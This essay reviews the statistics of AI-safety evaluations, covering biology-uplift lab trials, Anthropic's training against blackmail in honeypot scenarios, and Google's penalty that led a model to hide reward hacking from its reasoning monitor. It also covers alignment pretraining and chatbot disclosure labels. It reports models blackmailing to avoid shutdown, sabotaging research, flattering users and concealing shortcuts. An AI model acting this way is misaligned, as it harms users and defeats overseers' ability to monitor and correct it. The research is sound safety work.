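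These standards would rule out most of the existing evidence. Many of the non-significant results in Vaccaro and colleagues' list of public evaluations of dangerous uses come from very small groups. One study had 15 teams in total, and others had 8, 10 or 25 people in each condition. With 25 people in each group and a pass-or-fail task that about half of them pass, the smallest detectable difference under the sample size formula is 40 percentage points.

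The numbers in the proposal don't fully match its reasoning. A study with 95% power and a 5% significance level has a 5% chance of missing the effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, which treats the two errors as equally bad. This is better than the usual 20% chance of a miss and 5% chance of a false alarm, but if missing a danger is worse, researchers should accept more false alarms than misses. The equivalence test fits the argument better because it assumes there is a danger until the data show otherwise.

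A threshold of U = 5 also looks too high, at least for biology. That same fivefold increase more than doubled the outbreak forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues, so a much smaller increase could still be worth preventing. Like any relative figure, U also doesn't show the baseline. It is 5 whether the rise is from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%.

Higher power raises the 15.7 in the formula to 26, so a study needs two thirds more participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows how much recruiting such a study can take. The study set an uplift threshold in advance and compared an unreleased model with ordinary internet access on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams.

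### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest published trial of uplift in a physical laboratory shows how much these choices matter. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which was done for Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

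Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

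Nine people succeeded, 4 of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 1.4 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. It was 0.79 times the rate without AI, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Whether this effect is negligible depends on the threshold. The top of the interval is well below U = 5, so the data rule out a fivefold uplift for these people and these models. They also rule out an uplift of 15 points, which a co-author of the trial gave as an example of a larger effect in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But they don't rule out a doubling, such as a rise of 6.9 points in the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.5%. Hong and colleagues' statement that the models "did not substantially increase" completion is therefore a fair summary only if a doubling is not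 substantial.

The trial was too small because far fewer people completed all three core tasks than the researchers had expected. Growing cells was easier for novices than expected, but assembling DNA and producing a virus were much harder. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 75 people in each group would have given them 90% power to detect that 21.6-point gap. At the baseline they found, they would have needed about 320 people in each group to detect a doubling of the success rate with 80% power.

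Some other results suggest a modest benefit. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference of 13.6 points with an interval of −1.8 to 28.1. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data, but it describes single tasks, and someone building a virus has to complete all of them.

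Written tests show a larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. Answering questions is only part of what laboratory work requires, so the two results are compatible.

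The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Most of the work used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and METR notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the DNA task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded.

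Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to bad advice from the models, and found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They expect that newer trials could find more uplift. But after seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters made a median prediction that only 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026.

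## Measure what a change to training does

The effect of a change to a model's training is easier to measure than the effect of AI on novices in a laboratory, because a developer can train copies of one model in different ways and run the same tests on every copy thousands of times. Chance then matters less, but a model's score on a test can still improve without the model behaving any better elsewhere.

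### Teaching Claude not to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude models and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to prevent a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this. The researchers added to Claude Sonnet 4's post-training, which follows its training on general text and shapes how it behaves as an assistant. Then they tested it on "honeypots", scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it: blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The misalignment rate is the share of test cases in which the model takes the unethical action. Before the added training, it averaged 22% across the three kinds of scenario.

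The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like the test. Claude generated the scenarios, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. The transcripts totalled about 30 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This training reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%, or by about a third.

Next, the researchers kept the same kind of scenario and improved the responses. They gave the model extra instructions while it wrote them, for example to be open about its uncertainty and to object to unjust rules without breaking them, and deleted these instructions before training. The assistant in the new transcripts still did the right thing, but was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%. This figure comes from the best of eight sets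 of instructions, so it probably overstates the improvement slightly. Increasing the data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens lowered the rate further, to about 1%.

In the third dataset, users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. The assistant takes no actions, and nobody threatens to shut it down. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

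To find out why, the researchers removed steps from the process that had produced the advice. Claude normally drafts a user's question, revises it, answers it, and then rewrites the answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. The misalignment rate was 2% when the researchers left out the question revision and 19% when they left out the answer rewrite.

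| Comparison | Misalignment rate | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training, then 10,000 transcripts of good behaviour | 22% → 15% | Examples of the right action in scenarios like the test |
| Plain responses, then responses with more ethical reasoning | 15% → 3% | How the assistant explains the same decision |
| 29 million tokens with reasoning, then 85 million | 3% → 1% | The amount of data |
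| 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, then 3 million of advice | 1% → 1% | The kind of situation, how Claude wrote the answers, and the amount of data |
| Advice with rewritten answers, then without | 1% → 19% | The final rewrite |

The second row gives the best evidence that reasons matter, because the scenarios and the assistant's decisions were alike in both datasets. The datasets differed somewhat in size, but the results were similar when the researchers cut them all to 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements. The extra instructions may also have changed the tone or length of the responses, so the experiment doesn't prove that the reasons themselves caused the difference.

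The fourth row changes several things at once, so it cannot show that training on advice works better than training on test-like scenarios. The last row suggests that the quality of the answers mattered more. Without the rewrite, training on advice left the model at 19%, barely better than no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues say that the rewrite "accounts for a 19x reduction in misalignment rate". It is safer to describe this as a drop of 18 percentage points, because ratios become unstable when one of the rates is near zero. For example, leaving out the revised questions doubled the rate, from 1% to 2%, yet the researchers treat that difference as within the margin of error. Telling 2% from 1% reliably would take about 2,300 test cases for each model, by the sample size formula for comparing two rates.

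### When the score improves more than the model

Training on scenarios like the test can lower the score in two ways. The model may become generally less willing to harm people, or only learn how to respond to this kind of story. A held-out test unlike the training material can distinguish between these. Kutasov and colleagues ran an automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour and found that training on test-like scenarios lowered the honeypot score but did not reduce misalignment on the audit. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall audit result.

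Anthropic saw the same pattern in a model it released. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in other ways. After such training, a low score on the test is also no longer much evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

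A model can also pass a test because the test is too unlike its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, also misbehaves on unrelated questions. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad examples with ordinary helpful conversations. This seemed to work on the usual test questions, where OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code.

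The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as Python code, a format that resembles the bad examples. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned. The remedies in the study often lowered the rate on prompts like these too, but they helped much less than the usual test suggested.

A held-out test therefore has to differ from the training material in task as well as topic. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful responses for one topic and one task, such as medical advice, and then tested them on others. The misalignment spread easily to new topics, such as finance, but less easily to new tasks, such as summarising a text. So a test that changes only the topic could make a change in behaviour look more general than it is.

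Askin and colleagues also found that good examples from almost any topic and task brought misalignment close to zero on a wide range of prompts. Their result is more encouraging than Anthropic's, possibly because their models had behaved well before the researchers made them misaligned, so the good examples only had to restore earlier behaviour. Their prompts may also have lacked the cues that exposed the problem in GPT-4o.

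### A penalty for shortcuts

The measured effect of a change to training can be the opposite of its real effect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut the developers did not intend. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. They give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

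The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on LessWrong. They describe a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who measured shortcuts by counting those words would have concluded that the penalty was working well.

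These figures suggest that, for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, a reader of the reasoning would miss about 11 because they went unmentioned. If the total grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end, and the reader would miss about 46, roughly four times as many.

Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it isn't evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model learned what earned a high score.

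### Does writing about misaligned AI make AI misaligned?

Some of the text that language models are trained on describes AI systems that lie, seek power or resist shutdown. A model might learn from this text that people expect an AI to behave this way. If so, warnings about misaligned AI could help cause it. This idea is known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four language models from scratch whose training data differed only in its material about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns, and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The researchers trained one model on ordinary text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the data. For the other two, they used ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes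 situations, which made up about 1% of all tokens. The AI systems chose the misaligned action in one model's synthetic documents and the aligned action in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. For 2,671 of these, they had generated synthetic documents about similar situations, nearly 2,800 of each kind per question. They had generated none for the other 1,503, which served as a held-out test.

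| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI can clearly influence how a model answers. The documents about aligned AI lowered the misalignment rate by 36 points on questions that matched them and by 34 points on other questions, so almost all of the benefit carried over.

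The documents about misaligned AI had much less effect, although there were just as many of them. They raised the rate by 6 points on matching questions and not at all on the others. Even the 6 points are uncertain, because Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run for each model. Their error bars show how much the answers vary with the wording of the prompt, but not how much they would vary if the model were retrained. The model trained on thousands of stories about AI misbehaving in each situation scored about 50%, the same as a model choosing at random.

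The filtered model is better evidence for the claim. Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, which suggests that what people write about AI, as a whole, makes models choose worse. But the filter removed neutral and favourable text along with warnings and science fiction, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from text about misaligned AI.

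Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which reversed the effect. The model trained on extra text about misaligned AI now made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that training on more examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove later. However, when they added the text about misaligned AI only near the end of the initial training, it increased misaligned choices, and the increase lasted through post-training. Such text can therefore cause misaligned behaviour, but whether its net effect is harmful depends on when it is added and what training follows.

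The documents about aligned AI still helped after post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

Anthropic's work with commercial models supports this half of the result. In one experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The experiment did not test whether stories about bad AI do harm.

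### One essay among trillions of words

A writer may still wonder whether to publish an essay about how AI could go wrong. If the essay is 10,000 tokens long and a developer includes it in a training set of 10 trillion tokens, it makes up one billionth of the text. The synthetic documents made up 1%, ten million times as much, and raised the misalignment rate by at most 6 points. If the effect is proportional to the amount of text, the essay raises the rate by 0.0000006 points, and a thousand copies would raise it by 0.0006 points.

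The effect of a text may not be proportional to its share of the training data, since the first few documents on a subject could matter more than later ones. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured how the effect changes with that share in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. Just before post-training, they trained small models, with about a billion parameters, on either safety text or ordinary web text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. Later training in helpfulness made all the models refuse fewer harmful requests, but the drop was smaller for those trained on the safety text.

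This advantage was 9.1 points when the safety text amounted to about 1% of the training before it, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and about 0.5 points at 0.0125%. The 3.0-point figure is very uncertain because results varied widely between training runs. Taken at face value, it means a tenth of the text had about a third of the effect, roughly as if the effect grew with the square root of the amount of text. On that more generous assumption, the essay would raise the misalignment rate by about 0.002 points, which is still far too small for any existing test to detect. This estimate also uses the 6-point figure, although the effect was zero on questions without matching documents.

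The same reasoning does not apply to developers, who decide what goes into the whole training set. They can easily change 1% of the data, and the experiments suggest that adding text about aligned AI may be well worth doing. The estimate also leaves out some of the effects an essay might have. A detailed account of how developers monitor their models could give a model useful information, even if the text is too small to affect the model's general character. The essay may also influence its human readers, including how fast they develop AI, and this could easily matter more than its effect as training data.

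### What small models leave open

The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were far smaller and less capable than today's leading models, so the effect sizes may not carry over. They were tested on questions with only two possible answers, and they were not capable enough for realistic tests of using tools and acting over many steps. Leading companies also post-train their models far more extensively. Tice and colleagues used safety data that was mostly about harmful requests and offensive content rather than deception or power-seeking, and more relevant data might have reduced the differences between their models.

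Larger models could also be more sensitive to a change in training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers trained 13 models of different sizes on insecure code. The larger models generally became more misaligned (a correlation of 0.67), though this pattern depended mainly on models with more than 200 billion parameters. Two of the smallest, with 4 and 8 billion, hardly changed, and anyone who had tested only those two might have dismissed emergent misalignment as trivial. Training on insecure code is different from training on stories about bad AI, so this doesn't show that such stories affect larger models more, but it is a good reason not to assume that a small effect will stay small as models get larger.

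Even if the leading models were a thousand times as sensitive as the small ones, the proportional estimate for the essay would rise to only 0.0006 points, which would make little difference. But even a twofold difference in sensitivity could matter to a developer deciding what to do with 1% of its data.

### Whether the effect survives more training

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and a later stage can undo what an earlier one achieved. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 2,500 documents that presented concern for animals as a normal part of good decisions. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions and answers about animals, and scored both on a test of compassionate reasoning. Then they trained both copies further on unrelated instructions.

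| Unrelated training examples | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

The initial difference exaggerates the advantage of documents as a format, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. But that does not explain why the difference disappeared. A developer who tested the models immediately would have reported a 36-point effect, while one who tested them after 5,000 unrelated examples would have found almost no effect.

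This seems to contradict *Alignment Pretraining*, where the benefit of reading about aligned AI largely survived 2.15 million training conversations and further training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, since they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues added theirs before the model became one. Anthropic also found that the benefits of its constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good responses. However, that stage used tasks meant to make the model harmless, which would be more likely to preserve the benefit than unrelated training.

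These experiments don't yet let anyone predict which effects will last. Until they do, the most important figure is the one a developer measures after the last stage of training, on the version people will use.

A lasting effect may still not be the one the developer wanted. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the safety text preserved the habit of refusing without clearly making the answers safer. The models that kept more of their refusals also refused more harmless requests, and software ratings of how harmful their answers were showed at most a weak difference.

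### Large interventions with small effects

The size of an intervention can be a poor guide to its effect. At Anthropic, training on 30 million tokens of good examples lowered the misalignment rate by 7 points, while training on 3 million tokens of advice lowered it by about 21.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compares 1,449 training methods that AI agents devised to reduce failures such as deception and flattery. Methods that used more training data did not generally perform better. For hallucination, in which a model invents facts, better methods did tend to use more data, with a rank correlation of 0.66. But the best tenth of the methods used an average of 2,845 examples and the worst tenth 2,730, a difference of only about 4%. The rank correlation measures how consistently better methods used more data, but not how much more they used.

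More data of the same kind can still help. When Anthropic went from 29 million to 85 million tokens, the misalignment rate fell from 3% to 1%. But the content often matters more than the amount, partly because a model learns little from text that resembles what it has already trained on. That may be why adding another 1% of text about misaligned AI had so little effect in *Alignment Pretraining*. Ordinary text already contains many stories about misaligned AI, but probably far fewer detailed examples of an AI facing a hard choice and making the right one.

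Timing can matter as much as content. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding 0.5 billion tokens about aligned AI at the very end of initial training left the finished model making misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, nearly as good as the 13.2% from 5.5 billion tokens spread throughout. Lu and colleagues trained two models on the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders, then trained both to be more helpful. Refusal rates fell by an average of 21 points in the model trained on the safety text last, compared with 36 points in the other.

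## Measure what disclosure rules and warning labels do

Lawmakers rarely decide how developers train a model, but they often require developers to tell people something about it. The simplest of these rules are easy to test because researchers can randomly choose which users see a label.

### What the laws require

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person (European Commission, *Article 50*). It also requires machine-readable marks in AI-generated content and visible labels on deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, audio or video.

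Several US states have passed laws about companion chatbots, which keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) all require notices that the chatbot is not human, but their terms differ.

| Law | In force from | First notice | Reminders |
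|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | August 2026 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | None |
| New York | November 2025 | At the start, but no more than once a day | Every three hours of continued use |
| California | January 2026 | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | Every three hours, for known minors only |
| Washington | January 2027 | At the start | Every three hours, or every hour for minors |

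The reminders may reach fewer people than readers of the headlines would expect. An adult in New York who talks to an AI companion for two hours every evening will see one notice a day but never the reminder required after three hours. In California, the same adult may see no notice. An earlier version of California's bill would have required reminders for every user, but according to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments limited them to users the company knows are minors.

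### Two ways a notice could help

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people who know they are talking to an AI can make informed decisions and adjust how far they trust it. A notice can only help in this way those who would otherwise have been mistaken or unsure about whether they were talking to an AI.

A reminder might also affect people who already know they are talking to an AI. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, argued in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025) that users know a companion is an AI but start to treat it like a human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. Washington's legislature similarly worried that chatbots could make it harder for minors to tell human company from artificial company and lead to emotional dependency.

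Researchers can test the first explanation by finding out how many people are mistaken and whether correcting them changes anything. To test the second, they would have to follow companion users for weeks or months. Nearly all the experiments so far address the first.

### An AI label and a statement of intent

The most direct test of an Article 50 label took place in the week before the article came into force. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, recruited 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each of them one of 60 policy proposals. Participants rated the proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal.

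The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly varied what people saw on the screen:

- The control group (509 people) saw no label.
- The second group (494) saw a card with an official EU "AI generated" badge, which explained that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot and not a person. They could not move on for ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat.
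- The third group (497) saw the same card with three additions: a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, a copy of those instructions, and a note about the kind of evidence it would use. The banner repeated the warning.

Support for the proposals rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the statement of intent.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to compare the AI label with no label, setting bounds of 3.7 points either way. Those bounds are generous, because a label could remove 29% of the chatbot's effect and still count as "practically equivalent" to no label. After adjustment, the difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1, so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a sixth of the effect. A smaller reduction is still possible and might be worth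 having, because a banner costs almost nothing.

Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, which probably explains the result and also limits how large the benefit could be. In every group, 98–99% of people correctly said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, including those who had seen no label. If the label had corrected the other 1–2% and made them completely immune to persuasion, the average shift would have fallen by at most 0.25 points, assuming they were otherwise as persuadable as everyone else. To do more, the label would have had to affect people who already knew.

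This also means the experiment tested the label in a setting where the law might not require one. A provider does not have to disclose the obvious, although the Commission wants companies to interpret that exception narrowly. We can infer little from the result about a chatbot that passes for a human on the phone, where far more people might be mistaken.

The statement of intent lowered persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimates showed a reduction for all 60 proposals. People who saw it were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they argued back more in their heads. Some may also have understated how much they changed their minds to avoid seeming easily led, but that is unlikely to explain why persuasion fell by half.

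The benefit would probably be smaller outside an experiment. People can skip a card if they don't have to look at it for ten seconds, and they may stop noticing a warning they see every day. More importantly, the rule depends on the chatbot's operator to disclose the chatbot's purpose. If half of all campaigns ignored the rule, the average shift would be about 9.5 points instead of 6.3. The campaigns with the most to hide would be the least likely to comply. On the other hand, some people would refuse to talk to a chatbot that announced its purpose. The experiment could not measure this because it required everyone to complete at least two rounds.

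### Labels on messages and images

Prior knowledge cannot fully explain why AI labels fail to reduce persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested labels on written arguments, where readers often can't tell who the author is. They gave 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, a second that a human policy expert had, and a third nothing about the author.

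In the group with the AI label, 95% of readers thought the author was an AI, compared with 31% in the group with no label. The label therefore changed what most readers believed about the author, but it barely changed how much the messages persuaded them. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 2.0.

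This interval is consistent with a label that removes up to 18% of the effect. Gallegos and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 3 points, and they acknowledge that it could have missed a smaller one. If we treat the two experiments as measuring the same effect, the combined difference is 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 1.6. An AI label therefore seems unlikely to remove more than about an eighth of a political argument's persuasive effect, at least when the argument is based on facts and evidence.

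Older readers were a possible exception. They moved 3.1 points less when the message was labeled as coming from an AI than when it was labeled as coming from a human expert (interval 0.5 to 5.8). Age was the only one of five characteristics that made a difference, so the result needs to be replicated. Most of the proposed laws also raise a different question, which is how readers respond to an AI label compared with no label.

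Labels on images work better. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in what an AI-generated image seemed to show by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations (intervals 0.12 to 0.29 and 0.17 to 0.33). Labels also made people less willing to share the posts, but only by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. Labels probably matter more for images because a picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone photographed it, whereas the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

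A label can only help on the posts that carry it. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) examined posts about subjects such as elections and public health on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and found that the platforms had labelled only 33% of those that experts identified as deepfakes. When the researchers uploaded AI-generated content that carried standard technical markers of its origin, the platforms labelled 61% of it. If a label lowers belief by 0.25 standard deviations and appears on a third of deepfakes, it lowers belief by an average of only about 0.08 standard deviations across all deepfakes.

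Missing labels may also do harm. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images, and more doubtful of true claims illustrated with labelled images. If unlabelled deepfakes gained credibility in the same way, and a third of deepfakes were labelled, an increase of 0.12 standard deviations in belief in the rest would cancel the whole benefit of labelling. Nobody has measured whether the increase is that large on real platforms, but partial labelling could have a net effect close to zero even though each label works.

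### Warnings about flattery

Some lawmakers want labels that warn about specific dangers, such as sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. A random quarter saw no label. The others saw one of three banners: one said that the chatbot was an AI, another said that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third added a warning about harm to relationships and well-being to the second message.

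The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two stronger warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. They also reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity, trust in its performance and stated willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. They did not make people feel less understood or cared for.

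The researchers also measured the chatbot's influence by asking people how far they thought they were in the right and whether they would apologise or try to repair the relationship. Before the study, they chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect of interest. A label would count as having no meaningful benefit if the top of its 95% interval was below 0.15. In the table, positive numbers mean the label helped.

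| Label | Less sure of being in the right | More willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15), borderline | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14), too small to matter |
| Warning about sycophancy | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19), inconclusive | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17), inconclusive |
| Warning about sycophancy and its harms | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20), inconclusive | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09), too small to matter |

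Only two of the six results meet the researchers' own standard for showing that a label made no meaningful difference. The researchers correctly say that the warnings did "not reliably reduce" the chatbot's influence, but the paper's title claims more than the data support.

The results also don't clearly show that warnings change people's perception of the chatbot more than its influence on them. The strongest warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11, which was statistically significant, and people's confidence that they were in the right by 0.09, which was not. The 0.02 difference could easily be due to chance. It is still reasonable to conclude that any benefit from one conversation is small, since the intervals rule out anything much above 0.2.

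Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels could give a false sense of protection. This would be harmful if legislators required a banner instead of requiring companies to fix the chatbot's behaviour. However, the experiment measured influence only within a single conversation. If people who see the warning do come back less often, they will have fewer conversations, and the total reduction in influence could be larger than the one in the table.

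### Could reminders do harm?

New York's legislators wanted to stop lonely or vulnerable people from becoming too attached to a chatbot, and none of these experiments tested whether reminders do that. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo think reminders may fail at this and could even make things worse. Their February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, draws on earlier research and does not report a trial of reminders.

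The researchers point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companion is not human, and become attached anyway. Many people confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. Reminding them that the chatbot is not human could therefore encourage the behaviour the reminder is supposed to prevent. It could also distress someone who has no other company. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts in a person who wants to join the chatbot in its own world.

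Each step is plausible, but the argument lacks estimates of how many users would feel worse, by how much, or for how long. The case for reminders lacks them too. The effect could also depend on the wording. Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, that New York's law makes companions state that they are "unable to feel human emotion". That phrase comes from a separate bill in the New York State Senate. The section now in force only requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human, which may be less hurtful.

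A company could settle much of this by randomly varying the timing and wording of reminders for its regular users and measuring their loneliness, distress and time spent with the chatbot over several months. The company would have to measure these common outcomes because suicide is too rare for such a trial to detect a change. If a reminder contributed to one extra death for every 100,000 users, a trial of 10,000 people per group would most likely record no extra deaths, although the harm would be serious in a service with millions of users.

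### Two older disclosure rules

Other industries have lived with disclosure rules for longer, and researchers have measured what some of them achieved.

Since the early 2000s, US states have required companies to notify people when their personal data is lost or stolen. One aim is to reduce identity theft by prompting people to watch their accounts or freeze their credit. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared identity theft reports across states as they adopted these laws at different times. An early version found that the laws reduced identity theft by only 2% on average, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The published version found a 6.1% reduction in identity theft caused by data breaches.

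The effect of disclosure rules could not have been very large, because breaches accounted for at most 35% of known identity thefts. But identity theft cost American companies and consumers $56 billion in 2005. If losses fall in proportion to the number of thefts, even a 2% reduction saves about $1.1 billion a year, enough to cover the cost of many notification letters.

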